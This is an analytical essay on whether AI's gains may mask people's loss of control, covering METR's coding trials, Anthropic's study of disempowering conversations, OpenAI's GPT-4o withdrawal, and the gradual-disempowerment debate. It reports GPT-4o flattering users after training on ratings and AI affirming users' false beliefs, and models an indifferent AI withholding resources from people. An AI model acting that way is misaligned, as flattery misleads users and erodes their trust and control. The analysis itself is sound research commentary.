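Programmers were also among the first people found to misjudge how AI affected their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the design of a 2025 trial by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%.

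AI tools have become much better since then. In a later round of the experiment (METR, 2026), programmers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though either result could be due to chance. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by late 2025, and that the true saving could be much higher for the people and tasks missing from the experiment. Many programmers by then did not want to do certain tasks without AI, so they kept those tasks out of the study.

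The 2025 result was not an example of masking, because the programmers had no real gain that could hide a loss. But people can also overestimate a real gain. In METR's May survey (2026), the typical respondent thought AI had tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in value of any group, and METR suspects they had the 2025 result in mind.

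People who overestimate how much they gain from AI may accept a loss of control that the real gain doesn't justify. Suppose a programmer would give up her say over which tools she uses only if her output at least doubled. If AI raises her output by half but she believes it has tripled, she will accept a trade she would have refused had she measured the gain.

People can also enjoy handing over decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, by Anthropic researchers and two academics, used Claude to sort 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It flagged those in which the AI might leave people with false beliefs, or make moral judgements or choices for them in matters they cared about. In some conversations, users asked what to text a romantic partner, accepted the AI's wording with few or no changes, and returned for the next instruction. Severe cases of false beliefs, the most common type,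 made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they gave the flagged ones a thumbs-up more often than average. We would expect this if the help were pleasant enough to distract users from the decisions they had handed over. But only some people rate their conversations, and nobody knows how these users would have rated an answer that encouraged them to make up their own minds. Some may also have had good reason to want a decision made for them.

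Users gave lower than average ratings to conversations where they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values. This tells us little, because the researchers often identified such cases by looking for expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". The conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief are more informative. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy is unlikely to complain about the AI that agreed with them, and users rated these conversations above average, with most expressing no regret.

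OpenAI had already discovered that users' approval can be a poor guide. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. It said it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the new version in small tests had seemed to like it. At least some users objected once the flattery became obvious, though the company's tests had missed it. This kind of masking may not last long when people can compare responses with one another, but it is likely to last longer in private conversations, such as one about somebody's marriage.

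### When the provider changes the model

Liu and colleagues took GPT-5 away from their volunteers without warning. OpenAI did something similar to its customers on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many people had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and some had become attached to its manner. After they protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

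On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. In a service with 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people. OpenAI gave them two weeks' notice and did not put the decision to a vote.

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for retiring GPT-4o. Keeping old models running costs money, and the company had found GPT-4o praising terrible ideas. Its replacements were also better at most things, so most users lost nothing they cared about. Unlike the volunteers in the fractions trial, they still had an AI to ask. But OpenAI still made the decision. It brought GPT-4o back in August because enough paying customers complained, and by February too few of them were left to change the outcome.

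Switching to another company would not have helped GPT-4o's users much, because no other company could sell them that model. This sort of change can do more harm the weaker a person's own skills have become. Losing a model can be just a nuisance for a programmer who can still write the code herself, but one who never learned has to accept whatever the provider offers next.

Some developers do let users keep a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run a copy that the developer can't take back. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model on terms that also allowed people to alter it. R1 avoided subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Within a month the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to discuss them. Perplexity could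 therefore change some of the rules DeepSeek had built in, which no ChatGPT customer can do.

Suppose a firm with 20 staff pays £25 a month each for an online AI service, or £500 in all. It could instead run its own model on a £10,000 computer that lasts four years. The computer would cost about £208 a month, plus £150 for electricity and repairs and £200 for somebody's time to look after it. That makes £558, so the firm would pay £58 a month extra for a model that nobody could withdraw. A firm that has organised all its work around one model might think this worth paying. But the model would not improve unless the firm replaced it, and a better one might earn the firm far more than £58 a month.

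Smaller customers can get some of the same protection without buying a computer, because several companies may offer the same published model online. If one company raises its price or stops offering the model, the customer can switch to another and keep using the same model.

These benefits go to whoever chooses the model, and at work that is usually the employer. A bank that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that a supplier will change it. But its clerk still has to use whichever model the bank picks, and the bank can still leave out the button for cancelling a fee.

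## How far the precedents apply to AI

A clerk who has to use whichever AI model her bank picks is in much the same position as a machinist whose tapes came from the programming office. Comparisons like this one support a general argument:

1. In several past cases, a change that let people do, earn or buy more also moved decisions away from them, and sometimes the gain kept them from noticing.
2. AI shares the features that led to this result.
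3. So AI's benefits may hide a loss of control too.

The evidence that decisions moved away from people is much stronger than the evidence that gains kept them from noticing. Taylor's machinists, the car workers in Luton and Reddit's moderators all knew fairly well what they were losing. The precedents therefore give more reason to expect that AI will move decisions away from people than that people won't notice.

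### Cases chosen because people lost control

Braverman, Noble and Galbraith studied jobs and markets in which they thought people had lost control. Their cases can show how such losses happen but not how often. Suppose 100 new tools came into use over a century, and 20 of them moved decisions away from the people who used them. A historian who writes about ten of those 20 will find a loss every time. Few people write critical books about tools that leave decisions with their users, such as bicycles, so the other 80 are overlooked.

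Studies that picked their cases without knowing the outcomes are a better guide. Atack and colleagues found deskilling in about a third of factory operations, Keefe found almost no change in machinists' average skill, and Bloom's team found that the effect depended on the kind of software. These studies suggest that losses are common but not automatic, though they don't give a rate we could apply to AI.

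The bias can also run the other way. If a gain hid a loss completely, nobody complained, so historians have no complaint to find.

Figures on how many people use AI also can't show whether those people are losing control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that everybody could use AI to write all their code without losing any control that matters. It suggests combining such figures with interviews of users.

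### What AI has in common with the older cases

| Feature | Older case | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners collect what workers know | Taylor's metal-cutting experiments | Yes. A call centre's chatbot learned from its best agents |
| Owners can change the terms | Reddit's charges for outside apps | Yes for online services, no for a model that the user has downloaded |
| Leaving costs more over time | Sellers' reviews on Amazon | For some users |
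| Users can't see how the owner decides | Uber's fares | Largely, since companies reveal only part of how they train their models |
| Owners profit from taking decisions away | Cheaper labour in meatpacking | Often at work, less often when people pay for their own AI |
| Owners still need the people who do the work | General Electric's operators at Lynn | Less and less, if AI keeps improving |

Somebody who asks an AI for recipes can switch to another company's in a minute, but a firm that has replaced its bookkeepers with AI can't go back to people as easily. Suppose the bookkeepers cost £300,000 a year, the AI costs £50,000, and hiring and training new bookkeepers would cost £100,000. Without competition from other AI companies, the supplier could charge almost £400,000 in the first year before people became the cheaper choice.

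The last row is where AI may differ most from the older technologies, and the difference makes the precedents look too mild.

### Why institutions needed people

Managers at Lynn never locked the dials that let operators override the tape, because they depended on the operators to make good parts. Qin and Cheon list this dependence among the core claims of labour process theory, the research tradition that grew out of Braverman's book. Firms want to control workers but also need their initiative and cooperation.

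Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thinking.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose the influence that came from being necessary, and their votes and purchases also count for less.
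4. Where institutions already profit from things that are bad for people, AI will help them do those things more efficiently.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, firms that grow rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let them replace more.
6. In the end people may be unable to influence what happens, or even to get what they need to live.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit summarizes this argument as the claim that society serves people mostly because they are extremely useful to it. The argument doesn't require anyone to plan the outcome or any AI to rebel.

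A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey. A government that could tax AI companies and use machines to crush protests would need neither the workers nor the soldiers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a related point about national security in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They write that a country's influence used to rest on its wealth and population, but that its stock of advanced AI chips may matter more in future.

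Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to those that live on oil money and so depend less on taxpayers. The evidence from oil states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth went with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and remained one. If AI money works like oil money, its effect may depend heavily on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

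The treatment of pensioners is another reason to doubt that governments serve only the people they need. Most British pensioners no longer work, yet governments have raised the state pension faster than prices for years. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and most workers have a reason to support them because they expect to become pensioners themselves. It is harder to say what would happen if almost nobody worked.

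### How people could get richer and lose influence

Imagine a country of 100 people that produces £5 million a year, £3 million of it in wages and £2 million in profits. Everybody earns the same wage, but ten people own 90% of the businesses. The other 90 people get about £32,000 each in wages and profits. If they all stopped work, production would almost stop, so the owners and the government have to listen to them.

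Then AI takes over all the work and output triples to £15 million, all of it profit. The government takes half of the profits and shares the money equally. The 90 people now get about £83,000 each, including £75,000 from the government. They are more than twice as rich, but if they all stopped cooperating, production would carry on as before. They can still defend their payments by voting, if the vote works. If the government found a way to ignore the vote, they could not defend the payments by striking instead.

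Most of them would probably think the change had been good for them, and it might have been. They would find out how much influence they had lost only if somebody tried to cut the payments. The clerk whose kindly manager cancels any fee she asks about is in a similar position. Here the gain does help to hide the loss, because people whose incomes are rising have little reason to ask what secures them.

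Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, worked out when people could rely on being necessary. In the model, people and an AI divide resources. An AI that cares nothing for people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if

$$(1-\theta) + \gamma > x_h$$

where $1-\theta$ is the share of its output that the AI would lose without people's help, $\gamma$ is the share that people could destroy if the two sides fell out, and $x_h$ is the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose AI makes resources 20 times as productive, so people need only 5% of them. If the AI would lose 4% of its output without people's help, and people could destroy another 3%, a good deal is possible. If robots later reduce these figures to 1% each, the AI has no reason to leave people the 5%. If AI remains a tool, the same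 reasoning applies to whoever owns it.

Mohseni also found that people gain nothing from being necessary as a group if the AI can get the same help from any of several groups, because each has to undercut the others. The Flint strikers could stop General Motors because they acted together and held the dies and the engine plant.

The result depends on Mohseni's assumption that AI will need people less as it improves. New tasks for people might keep appearing, as they did after earlier waves of machinery. The model also measures whether people are as well off as before, not how much say they have. An AI, or an owner, that cared about people could keep them comfortable without leaving them any influence.

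### Replies to the argument

Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he described as very rough. He pointed out that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Audiences with money would still decide which films and books made a profit.

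Davidson thought the more likely result was that a few people would hold nearly all the power. He could not see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power as long as their AI did what they wanted. He guessed that everyone losing influence despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

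This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but most people still could. In the imaginary country, the ten owners keep their influence and the other 90 lose theirs. Formal ownership may also give less control than the objection assumes. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend them. However, kings lost that power mostly through wars and rebellions, so they are a poor example of a loss nobody noticed.

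*How to Count AIs* (2026) is a legal proposal to put AI agents inside special companies that people own. It answers the worry that this would speed up disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that much of the remedy must be political. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, automation would also weaken people's political power, so a political remedy is easier to obtain while employers still need workers.

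Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios like this one, each problem makes the next one worse and nobody organises to stop it. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811–12, the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

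Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but resistance often fails, and he accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. The writers did better. After a strike of almost five months, their union won a contract that stops studios from forcing them to use AI. The contract shows that people can still bargain over AI, but the writers won partly because studios needed scripts, which supports the view that bargaining power comes from being necessary.

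Some economists expect people to stay necessary. Mohseni quotes Erik Brynjolfsson's view that people keep their bargaining power when AI complements their work. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Suppose an hour of AI time earns £1,000 designing drugs, and the AI could do a client's accounts in six minutes. Doing the accounts would therefore cost £100 in lost drug design, so an accountant who takes five hours could charge up to £100, or £20 an hour. Smith's argument depends on AI staying scarce. If companies build so many chips that an extra hour of AI time earns only £10, the accountant can charge at most 20p an hour.

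### The case that AI gives people more control

The heads of the largest AI companies mostly describe AI as a source of abundance and personal power. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg predicted that everyone would have an AI to help them pursue their own goals. By contrast, he wrote, rivals wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on handouts. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that ideas and the means to carry them out would become abundant in the 2030s, and that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated. Both men have a commercial interest in these views, though they could still be right.

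AI makes planning cheaper. Taylor's planning department needed specialists, whereas one person with an AI can now design a product, write software and draw up a business plan. The woman who sells garden trowels on a marketplace would have lost $34,000 over three years by leaving, including $10,000 to set up a website. If AI cuts the cost of the website to $1,000, leaving costs her $25,000, and she will leave if the marketplace raises its fee by more than about 83 cents a trowel, rather than $1.13 as before. The other $24,000 comes from losing her reviews and her place in the search results, which AI can't replace.

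AI can also help people contest decisions. Hardly anybody hires a solicitor to contest a £30 overdraft fee, because a solicitor's letter costs far more than the fee, but an AI can write one for pennies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined an AI that helps people get everything their government owes them. Many people could use such help. According to the health research organisation KFF, Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44% of the refusals that were appealed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so others might win less often.

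AI-written letters help most when the rules favour the customer and somebody with the power to change the decision reads them. If 10,000 customers send letters, the bank can use its own AI to write 10,000 refusals. The customer also needs an adviser that works for her. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, responds to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's warning that companies could use personal advisers to manipulate people. Lang's own design would, he argues, rule out interference by third parties if its makers followed it. Customers may find it hard to check whether they have.

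Competition and downloadable models make it easier to leave a bad AI adviser for another, much as drivers can switch between makes of car. But Illich complained that people could no longer choose a town where they didn't need a car. Similarly, if employers, banks and courts all come to expect people to use AI, nobody will be able to do without it, even with ten companies to choose from.

At least one AI company leader takes the worry seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the whole population, and may stop working if that need goes away. He and Kulveit agree that people's power depends partly on being necessary. They differ more over what AI companies should do.

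### Who would have the control

Ford's workers knew that Ford ran the assembly line, and Reddit's moderators knew which chief executive to blame. Control lost to AI might go to an AI company, as when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, or to a state that uses AI to watch its citizens, but it might also go to no person at all.

Suppose two banks let AI decide who gets a loan because it costs less than employing loan officers. A manager who brought the officers back would have to charge more and would lose customers to the other bank. Both managers could overrule the AI, but neither could afford to do it often. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such risks systemic. They can arise without any AI behaving badly, and responsibility is spread across so many people that it is hard to hold anyone to account. Reuther could demand that General Motors open its books, but a union at one of these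 banks would be negotiating with a manager who has little room to give way.

The managers Braverman described took over the planning but still needed workers to carry it out. An AI agent can do both, so the people it replaces can't resist by adjusting the machines or slowing down their work. Workers in many physical jobs will probably keep this power for longer, because robots still lag behind software.

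People can also hand over control to an AI that only gives advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that such a system gains influence as its user stops questioning it. Suppose an AI gives someone 500 pieces of advice a year, 25 of them bad, and she spots the bad ones whenever she checks. While she checks 90% of the advice, she follows two or three bad pieces a year. Once she trusts the AI and checks only 10%, she follows 22 or 23. The AI hasn't changed, so testing it before release would not reveal the problem.

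Even an AI that always gave good advice might leave people with less control. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in everybody's interests and still ends up making their decisions, because people who decide for themselves get worse results. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for somebody who can't, and says that no reward can make up for losing one's autonomy. Davidson, by contrast, thinks that refusing to hand decisions to a wiser AI with good aims could be a grave mistake, and likens this to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

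Many of the men in Luton gave up some autonomy for higher pay, so Krook's claim is too strong for everyday choices. His comparison with conservatorship is also too strong as long as people can take their decisions back. Someone can stop letting an AI plan her meals at any time, but a person under a conservatorship usually needs a court to end it. However, Davidson's ten-year-old will grow up and take over the decisions, while people who hand theirs to an AI may lose the skills they would need to take them back.

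Davidson also expects a gradual loss to give people time to understand it and respond, so he would leave much of the work until the problem starts to show. This is sensible only if people notice the loss while they can still act. The 90 people in the imaginary country might notice nothing for years. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, doubts that noticing would be enough. He thinks stopping firms and countries from using AI would be much harder than pausing its development, because they are competing with one another.

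People in different countries might not all have to act at once to regain influence lost to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to get it back, and Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If one of them kept more decisions under human control, people elsewhere could see what they had given up and how much growth, if any, it had lost by doing so.
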